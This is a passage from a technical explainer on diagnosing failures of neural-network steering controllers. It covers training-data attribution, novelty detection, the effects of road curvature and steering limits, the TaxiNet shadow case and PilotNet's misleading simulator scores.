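The student argued that the training set was more likely to contain rare errors because it was larger. Corrupted labels are plausible, since the student considered the steering sensor and the data link unreliable. But a larger set also contains more good images, so a random split should leave about the same proportion of bad ones in each set.

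For the seven-layer network, the extra training error adds up to (6.78 − 0.10) × 7,258, or about 48,500. If labels and outputs both lie between −90 and 90, one image can contribute at most 180, so it would take at least 270 bad images to produce that total. A random split would then put about 90 more in each of the other two sets, and their errors would be just as high. Outliers can explain the difference only if a few corrupted labels lay far outside the intended scale. A single label of 50,000 could produce the whole difference, and it would have a 60% chance of landing in the training set. Printing the largest labels would quickly show whether any are that far out of range.

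Several other things can produce the same pattern:

- The two errors may be measured differently. Many training programs average the training error over a whole pass through the data, while the weights are still changing, but measure the test error afterwards. These networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using the current batch of images during training and usually stored averages during testing. The same weights can therefore give different outputs.
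- Augmentation can make the training images harder. In a separate experiment, the student trained a network on images shifted sideways. Its error was 7.4 on a set in which 85% of the images were shifted, but only 1.4 on unaltered test images. Nothing suggests that the three networks in the table trained on shifted images, but the experiment shows how easily augmentation produces such a gap.
- The test set may be easier or contain a different mix of scenes, such as fewer bends. This is unlikely with a random split of thousands of images, but it happens easily when someone splits the data by day or by route.

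The low test error is also weak evidence that the network steers well. The recordings hold about eight images per second, and a random split leaves roughly 84% of test images with an immediate neighbour in the training set. The network could do well on those images with little more than memorisation. When the student played the network's outputs over a continuous run, the steering often jumped to hard left or hard right, which is difficult to reconcile with an average error of 0.1°. The student suspected that the predictions might be out of sync with the images.

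A measurement mistake therefore seems more likely than a few hundred outliers. To check, an engineer would run the finished network on its training images with the same code used for the test images. If the error drops to the test level, the pattern came from the measurement. If it stays high, the engineer would sort the images by error and look at the worst fifty.

### Tracing a decision to training samples

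Sorting training samples by error finds those that the network fits badly. It can miss a wrong label that the network has memorised, and it doesn't show which samples caused a particular failure. Leave-one-out retraining tests this directly by removing one sample, training the network again and measuring how its output changes. PilotNet took about two weeks to train on millions of frames, so testing a million frames one after another would take around 38,000 years.

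Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate bad data, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Let f be the quantity to explain, such as the steering error in one scene. Let ℓ(z) be the loss on training sample z, and H the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Then

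influence of z on f = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each weight. Reading from right to left, ∇ℓ(z) is how the sample's loss changes with the weights, H⁻¹ converts that into a change in the weights, and ∇f converts the change in the weights into a change in f. The formula gives the effect on f of counting the sample very slightly more in training, so removing the sample from a dataset of n samples should change f by about −1/n times its influence.

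In the example with ten labels, the only weight is y, which training with squared error sets to 3°. If f is y itself, ∇f is 1. H is 2, and for the wrong label ∇ℓ is 2 × (3 − 30) = −54. The influence is 27, so the formula predicts that removing the label will change y by −2.7°. The true change is −3°, from 3° to 0°. The estimate is slightly off because it extrapolates from a tiny change in the label's weight in the loss.

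### Why influence estimates are unreliable in deep networks

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a loss that curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, because their loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions and engineers rarely train them to convergence. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to H so that its inverse exists, but the result no longer estimates the effect of leaving a sample out. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), it is closer to what would happen if the finished network were trained to unlearn the sample while keeping its weights and outputs close to their present values.

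In the image-recognition tests of *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), influence estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Later versions of PilotNet use a modified ResNet design.

Randomness in training also makes it harder to trace a failure to particular samples. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores from three common methods vary considerably with the order of the training data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) used a related method to predict the effect of removing single samples from a small network's training data. The correlation between predicted and actual effects approached 90%, but only when both were averaged over hundreds of seeds. Removing one sample had a real effect, but it was much smaller than the variation between seeds. If an engineer deletes a suspicious frame,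 retrains once and sees the failure disappear, that is therefore only weak evidence that the frame caused it.

Even a good influence score may be high for samples that are merely related to the failure. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with language models by removing every sentence with a certain grammatical feature or fact from the training text, then retraining to check that the model had learned it from those sentences. In the full model, the sentences with high influence scores were relevant on average but didn't always contain the feature or fact. For a steering network, the highest-scoring samples might likewise be similar-looking roads rather than the mislabelled frames.

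Tests on controllers are more discouraging. Li, Li and colleagues (*IF-CPS*, 2026) added faulty demonstrations to the training data of small behaviour-cloned controllers for six simulated systems, including a pendulum and a heating system. They measured how often a faulty demonstration ranked above a sound one, where 0.5 is chance. Standard influence functions scored 0.5 or less in 12 of 24 settings. Their own version explains broken safety limits as well as prediction errors, and accounts for how an early error grows. It did better in at least 18 settings, scoring 1.00 for the pendulum with 5% or 10% faulty data. Many of these scores are very uncertain because the tests used only three seeds.

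### Newer attribution methods for learned policies

A small prediction error can still ruin a drive, so newer methods for imitation-learned policies trace closed-loop success or failure back to the training demonstrations. In *CUPID*, Agia and colleagues let the trained robot attempt its task, typically 25 to 100 times. They estimate how strongly each demonstration encouraged each action the robot took, then add the estimates from successful attempts and subtract those from failed ones. A demonstration with a low total mostly encouraged actions that ended in failure.

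In the recycling bin task, this method favoured the pick-and-place demonstrations and raised the success rate from zero to between 84% and 88%. In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and the right motion depended on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, one motion happened to coincide with a white background, and the robot had learned to use the background to choose its motion. The method identified the demonstrations responsible, and retraining on a more balanced set raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. The problem was the mix of demonstrations, and a search for bad labels would not have found it because none of the demonstrations was wrong.

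*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made such estimates practical for robot models with billions of parameters, cutting the computation for one dataset from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. On six real tasks, a model trained on the best two thirds of the demonstrations succeeded in 68% of attempts, against 60% for a model trained on all of them. With 150 attempts each, that difference could be chance. A model trained on the two thirds that scored highest on expert-defined quality succeeded in only 47%, which is more evidence that tidy demonstrations aren't always the useful ones.

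Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, estimated the value of each of 208,413 simulated scenes for training a driving planner called DiffusionDrive. To check the estimates, they divided the scenes into five equal groups by value and retrained the planner without each group in turn. Trained on all the scenes, the planner scored 84.3 on NAVSIM. Removing either of the two lowest-valued groups raised the score, by 0.7 and 1.4 points, while removing the highest-valued group lowered it by 1.3. Removing whole groups tests the estimates much better than removing single scenes, because the effects are large enough to measure. Differences of about a point may still depend partly on the random seed.

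The group also estimated the value of the same scenes for two other planners, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11. Some of this disagreement may be noise in the estimates. But a wrong label is wrong for every network, so the disagreement suggests that a low value often reflects how well a scene suits one particular network. A low value is therefore a reason to inspect a scene, but poor evidence that its label is wrong.

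With very simple learners, researchers can work out exactly how a training experience affected a decision. The driving program in *D'BEAST* stores its estimates in a table, so Irfan and colleagues could delete any experience and replay the rest of the training log exactly. For 25 of the 47 decisions they examined, deleting or altering a single bad experience was enough to change the program's choice. In one case, the program braked and steered left because driving straight on from the same situation had once taken it off the road. In a neural network, all the training samples change a shared set of weights, so any single sample is usually much less responsible for a wrong decision.

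For a steering network, attribution is best used to produce a short list of training frames that may have caused the error. An engineer can inspect these frames, correct any wrong labels and retrain with several seeds. Comparing the results with networks trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen frames would show whether the listed frames mattered.

### Detecting novel inputs

Training data can't fully explain how a network steers in a scene they don't include, so some systems try to recognise such scenes while the car is driving. One common detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. It is trained on the same images as the steering network, so it should rebuild unfamiliar scenes badly. The detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between original and rebuilt pixels,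 exceeds a threshold.

An autoencoder's mean squared reconstruction error measures how many pixels are unusual, which may have little to do with steering. In an image of 209 × 113 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a harmless shadow that changes half the pixels by 0.1 can add up to 0.005 to the error. A missing piece of lane marking that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 can add at most about 0.001, so the shadow may count five times as much. An autoencoder can also accurately rebuild scenes unlike any in its training data, and the error then fails to flag them as outliers.

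Other detectors measure distance in feature space, meaning between the steering network's internal values, as Roosild did with the Mahalanobis distance. These detectors are less likely to flag a harmless shadow as an outlier, but they miss any difference that doesn't show up in those values.

Either kind needs a threshold. If 99% of ordinary frames fall below it, a car that processes ten frames a second will average six false alarms a minute, usually in bursts because successive frames look alike. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the novel scenes.

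An alarm just before a failure doesn't prove that novelty caused the failure, and neither does a large distance from the training data. In a simulator, an engineer can replace the strange object with a familiar one of the same size in the same place. If the car still fails, the object's strangeness was probably not the cause. If the car succeeds, training the network on objects like the strange one would show whether the problem was a gap in the training data that more examples can fill.

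Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, measured how poorly alarms can match failures. They simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image, and a simple formula converts these into steering. They calculated which starting positions would lead the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds, then compared these with two kinds of alarm.

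An alarm based on the network's prediction error flagged some positions from which the aircraft stayed safely on the runway, and missed others where a small error grew into a failure. An alarm based on disagreement among five networks did no better, because the networks disagreed in some harmless positions and agreed on wrong answers with high confidence in some dangerous ones. Neither alarm measures novelty directly, but novelty detectors have the same limitation, since they also assess an image without information about where the vehicle will end up.

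The group instead trained a detector on 240,000 images labelled by whether the aircraft would later leave the runway. It classified about 90–98% of images correctly at times of day or airports it hadn't trained on. It also learned to associate some runway markings with failures, because the steering network confused them with the centre line. But it missed failures on a runway with yellow lines, since none of its training runways had any.

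Runway markings are common on runways, and a car can also mishandle a familiar scene. PilotNet swerved at off-ramps because its images were too coarse, but off-ramps are an ordinary part of highway driving, so a novelty detector could have worked perfectly without flagging them.

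## Lane shape and other outside factors

Learned steering controllers often fail on bends, even though bends, like off-ramps, are an ordinary part of driving. In one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, four models passed 33–56% of turns at junctions, compared with 87–91% of equally long stretches of straight road. But turns differ from straight roads in several ways, and some of those differences have little to do with the network.

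### How a bend can cause a failure

The lane may leave the camera's view on a bend. If a car on a bend of radius R points along its lane, the lane s metres ahead appears s/(2R) radians to the side. PilotNet's early input image was about 54° wide, so it showed the lane up to a distance of about 0.94R. That is 94 m on a bend with a 100 m radius, but only 11 m in a junction turn with a 12 m radius. If the car points 5° too far outward in that turn, the distance shrinks to 9 m. A hedge or parked van on the inside of the bend can hide the lane even sooner.

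A bend may also need more steering than the car can deliver, because the tyres have limited grip and the steering motor has limited strength and speed.

Sharper bends also leave less time to correct errors. Suppose a network steers 10% too little on every bend. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, its curvature error is 0.001 per metre, which takes a car travelling at 20 m/s to the lane boundary in about two seconds, as in the earlier example. With a radius of 1,000 m, the error is a tenth of that, and the car takes 6.7 seconds to reach the boundary.

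*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) uses similar reasoning to find the largest steering error a car can tolerate. If the front wheels are off by Δδ radians for T seconds, a car with speed v and wheelbase L drifts sideways by about

v² Δδ T² / (2L)

Setting this equal to the room on each side gives the limit for Δδ. The paper puts T at 1.85 seconds, based on the steering bias at which a simulated car began to leave its lane on a highway. For a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase and 0.9 m of room, the limit is 0.20° at 20 m/s and 0.13° at 25 m/s. The paper used the same T for a second road, but if a network detects its errors more slowly on bends, T would be larger there and the limit even lower.

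Finally, sharp bends are often a coverage gap. Unlike the other problems, more recordings can fix this one.

### Steering and acceleration limits

A car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R to follow a bend. Banking, the sideways slope of the road, can supply part of this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, write the acceleration that the steering has to provide as

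a = v²/R − gφ

where g is 9.81 m/s² and φ is the bank angle in radians. On a bend with a radius of 100 m and a bank angle of 0.05 radians, or about 3°, a is 3.5 m/s² at 20 m/s and 5.8 m/s² at 25 m/s.

How quickly the steering has to build up can matter more. The researchers assume that the steering motor's torque is proportional to a, with a constant K. At constant speed and banking, the torque then has to change at a rate of

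K v³ × (change in curvature per metre of road)

Two of the three powers of v come from v²/R. The third comes in because a faster car reaches each change in curvature sooner. Going from 20 to 25 m/s multiplies the required rate by 1.95.

Suppose a road's curvature rises from 0 to 0.01 per metre over 40 m. To follow it, a car's sideways acceleration must grow by 2.0 m/s² each second at 20 m/s and by 3.9 m/s² each second at 25 m/s. If the steering system can increase it by at most 2.5 m/s² each second, the car follows the road at the lower speed. At the higher speed, it is 0.96 m off its line after the 40 m, with a wheel over the lane boundary. This can happen even if the network outputs the correct path throughout.

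More examples of steering through this bend wouldn't help, but the car could slow down before it. The limit is therefore an outside factor if the driver sets the speed, because the network can then do little about it. If the network sets the speed, entering the bend too fast is the network's error.

Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) note in *OpenLKA* that manufacturers such as Volkswagen deliberately cap the steering torque so that the system can't startle the driver with a sudden movement. For heavily loaded lorries, rolling over may be the main danger. In simulated tests in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with a Clothoid-Based Lateral Controller* (2026), the faster a vehicle went, the gentler the curve at which it rolled over.

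*DrivingBench* (2026) shows how easily an observer could confuse a steering limit with a bad decision. In its tests, general-purpose models that process images and text drove a real Toyota Corolla between lines of cones, and the operator braked to end ten of the eleven attempts. In one attempt, the model misjudged which side of a line of cones its lane was on. In another, the measured steering was only about 1% two seconds after the model's command, and the car kept going nearly straight. The car missed its path both times, but a log of commanded and measured steering makes the two cases easy to tell apart.

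### Curvature as a cause and a confounder

The causal links run as follows:

- Curvature affects failure directly, through the camera's view, the steering limits and the time left for correction.
- Sharp curvature also goes with few training examples, which increase the network's error and so the risk of failure.
- Curvature affects speed, because drivers slow down for bends, and speed affects failure.
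- The type of road affects both curvature and other conditions. A country road may have sharper bends, more worn markings and less lighting than a motorway.

Curvature confounds the link between scarce data and failure, because scenes with few training examples may mostly be sharp bends that would be difficult anyway. Comparing scenes with equal curvature but different numbers of training examples separates the effect of scarce data from that of curvature.

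Comparing sharp and gentle bends at the same speed measures how dangerous a sharp bend is for a car that doesn't brake. Comparing them at the speeds cars actually drive includes the benefit of slowing down, so it measures the danger in normal use. Both comparisons are useful, but they can give very different answers.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of this confounding. The study looked at cars whose dashboards show whether the lane-keeping system has detected the lane, alongside openpilot's confidence in its own view of the same road. When the dashboard showed the lane as detected but openpilot's confidence was low, drivers made a strong steering input within three seconds 27% of the time, compared with 6% when neither indicated a problem. It looks as if drivers were correcting cars that could no longer detect the lane.

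The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for road markings, lighting, road surface, speed, a car in front and vehicle model. When they also adjusted for the sideways acceleration the road required, the ratio fell to 0.89 (95% interval 0.62 to 1.27), and there was no longer any sign of a link. The drivers had mostly been steering through bends, where openpilot also tends to be less confident.

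### Failures in production lane-keeping systems

Wang and colleagues analysed failures in over 60 car models on real roads. Their data include more than 200 hours of driving in Florida from the summer of 2024 and more than 80 hours from volunteers in over 30 regions. The recordings contain the cars' internal messages, video, and openpilot's estimates of lane position and road curvature. A vision-language model labelled the weather, lighting and other conditions.

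The researchers collected cases in which the car was more than 0.25 m from the lane centre or the system switched off, and used the signals to distinguish three kinds of failure:

- In a perception failure, the system loses the lane lines or detects the wrong ones. On a white road with white lines, one car drifted 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left while a lorry was passing.
- In a planning failure, the system detects the lines but chooses a poor path. At a merge, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 0.4 m to the left despite clear detection, and its lane keeping later switched off.
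- In a control failure, the car can't follow the path. On a sharp left bend, an Ioniq 5's sideways acceleration didn't build up as fast as the bend required, and the car ended up 1.2 m too far to the right.

The control failure is the most convincing diagnosis, because the researchers could compare the required acceleration with the actual one. The planning diagnosis is weaker. The researchers contrast the Ioniq with a Ford Mach-E that stayed centred, and suggest that the Ford follows whichever lane line doesn't change. But the Ford was driving where a lane split off and the Ioniq where one merged, so both the car and the road differed.

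Detection signals can also mislead. Yang and colleagues estimate that the dashboard status reported only 47% of the seconds in which lane markings were hard to perceive. The figure was 79% for the one Honda model they analysed but below 50% for Toyota and Hyundai. An engineer who relies on this signal could therefore mistake many perception failures for planning or control failures. The estimate depends heavily on openpilot's confidence, which is an imperfect measure of visibility.

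Faded markings, low contrast between markings and road, and sharp bends were the leading factors in the collected failures. In models trained to predict failures from road conditions, the risk of drifting rose markedly above a curvature of 0.006 per metre (a radius of about 167 m), and lane keeping became less reliable above about 98 km/h.

### What the production data can support

To tell whether a road condition raises the failure rate, we need to compare its share of failures with its share of driving. If 30% of failures happen on faded markings, and 30% of the driving does too, faded markings add no risk. If only 5% of the driving is on faded markings, the failure rate there is about eight times as high as elsewhere. The test drivers in Florida also chose difficult roads, so the shares of failures partly reflect where they drove.

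Wang and colleagues' ranking of leading factors counts only the failures, but they also collected a comparable amount of normal driving, which allows a case-control comparison. Suppose markings are faded in 30% of the failure recordings and 10% of the normal ones. The odds ratio is then (0.30/0.70) / (0.10/0.90), or about 3.9, which is evidence of a link even though failures are heavily over-represented in the data. The odds ratio doesn't give the number of failures per kilometre, and road type or curvature can still confound it.

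The curvature threshold of 0.006 isn't a physical limit either. According to the dataset paper by Wang and colleagues, the 0.25 m cut-off is the 75th percentile of the deviations in their data, so a quarter of the driving exceeds it by definition. A car 1.8 m wide that is 0.25 m off centre in a 3.6 m lane is still 0.65 m from the nearer lane line. A curvature of 0.006 requires a sideways acceleration of 0.6 m/s² at 10 m/s but 3.75 m/s² at 25 m/s, so no single curvature can be the limit at every speed.

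Another weakness is that both lane position and curvature are estimates from openpilot's network. Yang and colleagues found that the network's confidence tended to be lower on sharper bends, so its estimates are probably least accurate where many of the failures occur. Video and driver takeovers can confirm a departure of a metre, but an apparent deviation of 0.3 m could be mostly measurement error.

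The link between curvature and deviation is also less simple than the study suggests. Its fitted line is

deviation in metres = −8.327 × curvature + 0.214

The negative slope means that cars drift further towards the outside as bends get sharper. At a curvature of 0.05, the line gives a deviation of 0.20 m or 0.63 m, depending on the direction of the bend. The dataset paper reports practically the same slope, but also deviations of up to almost 1.5 m above that curvature, so a straight line evidently doesn't describe the sharpest bends. One plausible reason is that the deviation grows much faster once the steering reaches its limit.

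The dataset paper also reports that the deviation at a given curvature differs between entering and leaving a bend, so curvature alone can't determine the deviation. Either a limit on how fast the steering can change or a delay would produce such a difference.

Many production systems detect lane lines and pass them to a separate planner and controller, instead of using an end-to-end network. The evidence about steering limits still applies to a learned controller that uses the same steering motor with the same limits. The evidence about faded markings may not apply to an end-to-end network, which can also use kerbs, barriers and other surroundings, as PilotNet apparently did in Las Vegas.

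### TaxiNet and the aircraft's shadow

Simulators make it much easier to isolate an outside factor. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) investigated TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. As in the taxiing tests by Gupta and colleagues, a network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image, and a separate controller steers.

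Each simulated run lasted 30 seconds and had its own time of day, cloud, rain, starting position and heading. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centre line in the first ten seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55% of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9% it left the runway. The group that ran the tests didn't know which images Boeing had used for training, so they couldn't use that knowledge to target particular gaps.

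The researchers plotted the results against each factor. The aircraft did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim, and where a second runway crossed the first and interrupted its markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was harder to explain. Brightness couldn't be the reason, because the aircraft did very well at noon, the brightest time. Cloud cover worsened its performance at 8 am but improved it at 2 pm.

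The images suggested that the aircraft's own shadow was the cause. The shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and clouds make it much fainter. The researchers repeated the cloudless runs from a fixed position with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic afternoon results disappeared. This is a very clean swap test because the time of day, the runway and the network all stayed the same.

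Next, they replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft now met the requirement every time, so the controller worked when it had correct information and did not cause these failures by itself. A more cautious controller might, however, have coped better with brief errors in the estimates.

The researchers then trained a new network on the same number of images as before, covering a wide range of times, weather and positions. Success rose to 82%, and the network performed consistently throughout the day. The original training images had presumably included too few such shadows. If so, the shadow and the gap in the training data jointly caused the afternoon failures, since removing either one ended them.

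The runway crossing was harder to fix. A new training set with extra images from around the crossing raised overall success to 86%, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centre line there. Training the 82% network further with extra images of the crossing reduced its overall success to 73%, while adding the same number of ordinary images raised it to 85%. The network may have been too small, or a single image without clear markings may not contain enough information, but the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

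### Tests with a reference controller

The TaxiNet researchers kept the controller and replaced its input. Another approach is to replace the whole learned controller with a reference controller that receives the true lane position, then run it on the same road. The speed, starting position, steering delay and vehicle should be the same. Running the reference both with and without the car's steering limits helps to locate the problem in a drive that the learned controller has failed:

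| Reference with steering limits | Reference without steering limits | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The learned controller is at fault |
| Fails | Succeeds | The steering limits are too tight for this bend at this speed |
| Fails | Fails | The speed is too high for the tyres, or the reference or the test is faulty |

However, a reference that knows the whole road has an unfair advantage. To test whether the camera's view is the problem, an engineer can give the reference only the part of the lane that the camera can see. If the reference fails with that part but succeeds with the whole lane, the restricted view is enough to explain the failure.

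This test also protects a network from unfair blame. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many methods for generating difficult tests ignore what the vehicle can do, and so create situations that no controller could handle. They call the result a false rejection.

A recorded human drive is an easier reference to obtain. Gao and colleagues replayed such drives in their three simulators, and the replays passed between 88% and 100% of the turns. In one simulator, 12 turns failed because the human had gone outside the mapped driving area by less than 0.8 m. A model that fails on those turns may be driving no worse than the human did. A replay also can't react to traffic that the simulator adds, so it is a poor reference when other cars matter.

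The lane centre isn't always the best reference for judging steering, either. Wang and colleagues found that skilled human drivers move slightly towards the inside of a bend, while lane-keeping systems drift outwards. A network that imitates human drivers may therefore have learned to leave the centre, so an engineer should compare how far it moves from the centre, and in which direction, with what the drivers it learned from did.

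### Mirrored bends and factor-by-factor tests

Mirroring a road in a simulator turns a left bend into a right bend with the same curvature, length and banking. If a network fails only on the left version, curvature alone probably isn't the reason. The cause could be a steering offset, an off-centre camera, or a shortage of left bends in the training data, as in the invented dataset above.

The lanes have to match as well as the roads. Where traffic drives on the right, a car's lane is on the inside of a right bend and the outside of a left one. If the lanes are 3.6 m wide and the road's centre line has a radius of 50 m, the inner lane has a radius of 48.2 m and the outer lane 51.8 m, a difference of about 7%.

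A one-sided failure doesn't prove that the training data are one-sided. When Gao and colleagues rotated cars at the entry to a junction, two models failed only when the car pointed towards the inside of the turn, while another failed only when it pointed towards the outside. In a separate test, replacing the control system changed the side on which one model's turns failed.

To test whether networks fail on sharp bends only because these are rare in the training data, an engineer can train several new networks on equal numbers of separate sharp-bend and gentle-bend scenes, with similar light and markings and the same total amount of data as before. Suppose the original networks fail on 12% of sharp bends and 2% of gentle ones, while the new networks fail on 5% and 2%. Unequal exposure then accounts for 7 percentage points of the original 10-point gap between sharp and gentle bends. The other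 3 may come from the steering limits, the view or the shorter time for correction, but sharp bends may also need more training examples than gentle ones.

For markings and light, the best test is to keep the bend and change one factor at a time, then change them together. These invented results show why the combination matters:

| Road | Failures in 100 drives, fresh markings | Failures in 100 drives, worn markings |
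|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 | 3 |
| Sharp bend | 6 | 22 |

In 100 drives per condition, worn markings add 2 failures on the straight road and 16 on the bend, a difference of 14 (95% interval roughly 4 to 24). An engineer who tested only straight roads would have dismissed worn markings as a minor problem. The dataset paper by Wang and colleagues describes a real case in which a car on a closed road crossed into the oncoming lane on a sharp bend with worn markings. But the paper has no matching drives on fresh markings, so it can't show how much the wear contributed.

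Some outside factors affect steering in more than one way. Rain, for example, hides lane markings and makes the road slippery. In a simulator, an engineer can test these effects separately by pairing a rainy image with dry-road grip, then a dry image with wet-road grip. If only the rainy image causes failures, better tyres won't help. The simulated rain has to look realistic, since a network may also react to image artefacts.

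### Speed and the order of bends

Studies of simulated roads show that a bend's difficulty depends on what comes before it. Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025), in *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, tested a simulator's built-in driver on 10,000 roads, and it failed on 3,853. Features such as the number of turns and the average turning angle didn't clearly separate the failures from the successes. An apparent separation in a small sample faded as the dataset grew.

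The driver could pass a very sharp bend near the start because the car was still slow, then fail on a gentler bend after a long straight. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² reaches 10 m/s after 25 m and 30 m/s after 225 m. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, these speeds require sideways accelerations of 1 and 9 m/s². The same bend can therefore be easy or practically impossible, depending on how long the straight before it is.

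In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 6,122 simulated roads, half of which produced failures. The difficult roads typically had long straights followed by sharp bends. Their best model for predicting failures scored 0.889 with road features alone, 0.783 with vehicle features alone and 0.936 with both, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

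The higher combined score doesn't prove that the vehicle features cause failures. Two of them, the strongest steering input and the activity of the stability control system, may result from the car already sliding out of its lane. Road length had the strongest correlation with failure, with more failures on shorter roads, but the researchers don't think length itself affects the driving.

The driver in both studies receives the road's shape directly and doesn't use a camera. Poor visibility and gaps in a vision network's training data therefore can't explain these failures, which is good evidence that road shape and speed alone can cause them. The studies can't show how often a camera-based network fails on such roads for other reasons, because they didn't test one.

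### Failures in easy cases

Failures caused by physical limits should follow an orderly pattern. If a car can follow a bend with a 60 m radius at 15 m/s, physical limits can't explain a failure at the same speed on a bend with an 80 m radius, provided that the surface and banking are the same and the curvature doesn't change more abruptly on the wider bend. Such a failure points to the network or to something else that differs between the scenes.

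Li and colleagues tested eight driving systems on merging, lane changes and junctions, varying the difficulty by changing the distances to other cars. All four end-to-end AI systems sometimes failed an easier case after passing a harder one, at rates of 1.7–7.3% in the types of test where this happened. Of the four systems built from separate modules, only one did this, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

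These tests concern traffic rather than bends, but they give a reason not to test only the sharpest bend and assume the network can handle all the others. The researchers also cite earlier tests in which rotating a whole traffic scene on the map, without changing any relative distances or speeds, turned a pass into a failure. In their own tests, a system called LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a car 35 m from the merge point. When they added a second car behind it, 45 m from the merge point, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second car did not make the original gap any smaller.

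## Failures produced by the test itself

When a car fails an easy case after passing a harder one, either the network or the test may be at fault. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. A false alarm is a simulated failure that wouldn't happen on a real road, so engineers waste time looking for a fault the network doesn't have. False confidence arises when driving is easier in the simulator than in reality, which hides real failures. PilotNet's developers ran into false confidence in 2019.

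### PilotNet's misleading simulator scores

The PilotNet group tests its networks in a simulator built from recorded drives. At each moment, the software takes the recorded frame nearest to the simulated car and warps it to imitate the view from the car's position. The images show real roads, and the test is still closed-loop. But the group used the same warp to make the shifted and rotated training images, so they also contain the distortions that come from assuming the ground is flat.

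Scores in this simulator had predicted driving on the road well. In mid-2019, after the group had added training data and adjusted the network's structure and data sampling, the simulated mean distance between failures kept rising, but the real car became less stable. A clue came from some recordings of lane changes that had been included in the simulator tests by accident. In these replays, networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly.

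Bojarski and colleagues eventually realised that distortions in the simulated images revealed the human driver's path. The further the simulated car is from that path, the more the software has to warp the image. A network that steers to reduce the distortions will therefore follow the human anywhere, including into the next lane. It couldn't steer this way on a real road, where the images don't have these distortions.

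The training labels encouraged the network to use the distortions, because at the time the labels were the paths that humans had driven. Suppose the human is h metres left of the lane centre, and the software shifts the view a further d metres left. The label then leads d metres back to the right. The lane markings show only the total, h + d, so a network that relies on them can't work out d exactly. The distortions do reveal d, so they are a better guide to the label than the road itself. If the label is the lane centre instead, the car has to move h + d metres, which the network can work out from the markings but not from the distortions.

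The group had also been choosing its designs and settings by their simulator scores, which favoured networks that relied on the distortions. Networks learned to use the distortions even when they weren't visible, in artificial images of perfectly flat ground where the warp leaves only subtle traces in the pixels.

More accurate geometry doesn't solve the problem. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same fault in a simulator from comma.ai, the company behind openpilot. This simulator estimates the distance to each point instead of assuming flat ground. *GA-Drive* (2026) lists typical flaws in such shifted views, including empty pixels caused by rounding errors and pixels copied from the wrong place because of poor distance estimates. Goff and colleagues also built a simulator in which a learned model generates the video, but the video showed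 too small a shift when they moved the simulated car 0.5 m sideways.

### The lane-edge test

To measure how much a network relied on the distortions, the PilotNet group drove the same lane of a New Jersey highway twice, once near its left edge and once near its right edge. The network then drove through both recordings in the simulator. A sound network should take the same line in both, since the lane is the same. A network that relies on the distortions moves towards whichever edge the human was near. The score is

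score = ½ × |(y_L − y_avg)/h_L + (y_R − y_avg)/h_R| × 100%

where y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the left and right recordings, y_avg is the mean of these two, and h_L and h_R are the human's average distances. Distances to the left are positive and those to the right negative.

In the group's example, the human drives 1 m to the left and then 1 m to the right, while the network drives 0.5 m to the left and then 0.5 m to the right. The average y_avg is zero, so the score is

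½ × |0.5/1 + (−0.5)/(−1)| × 100% = ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) × 100% = 50%

The network has moved half as far from the centre as the human did. Subtracting y_avg removes any constant offset, so a network that drives 0.3 m left of centre in both recordings scores 0%. A low score therefore rules out the fault it measures but doesn't show that the network drives well.

Networks trained on human paths and tuned for the simulator often scored above 50%. Those trained on lane centres scored below 5%, and the group reports that they drove very well on the road. The paper gives no before-and-after figures for road driving, so the scores are stronger evidence that the labels mattered.

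### Labels, image processing or the test?

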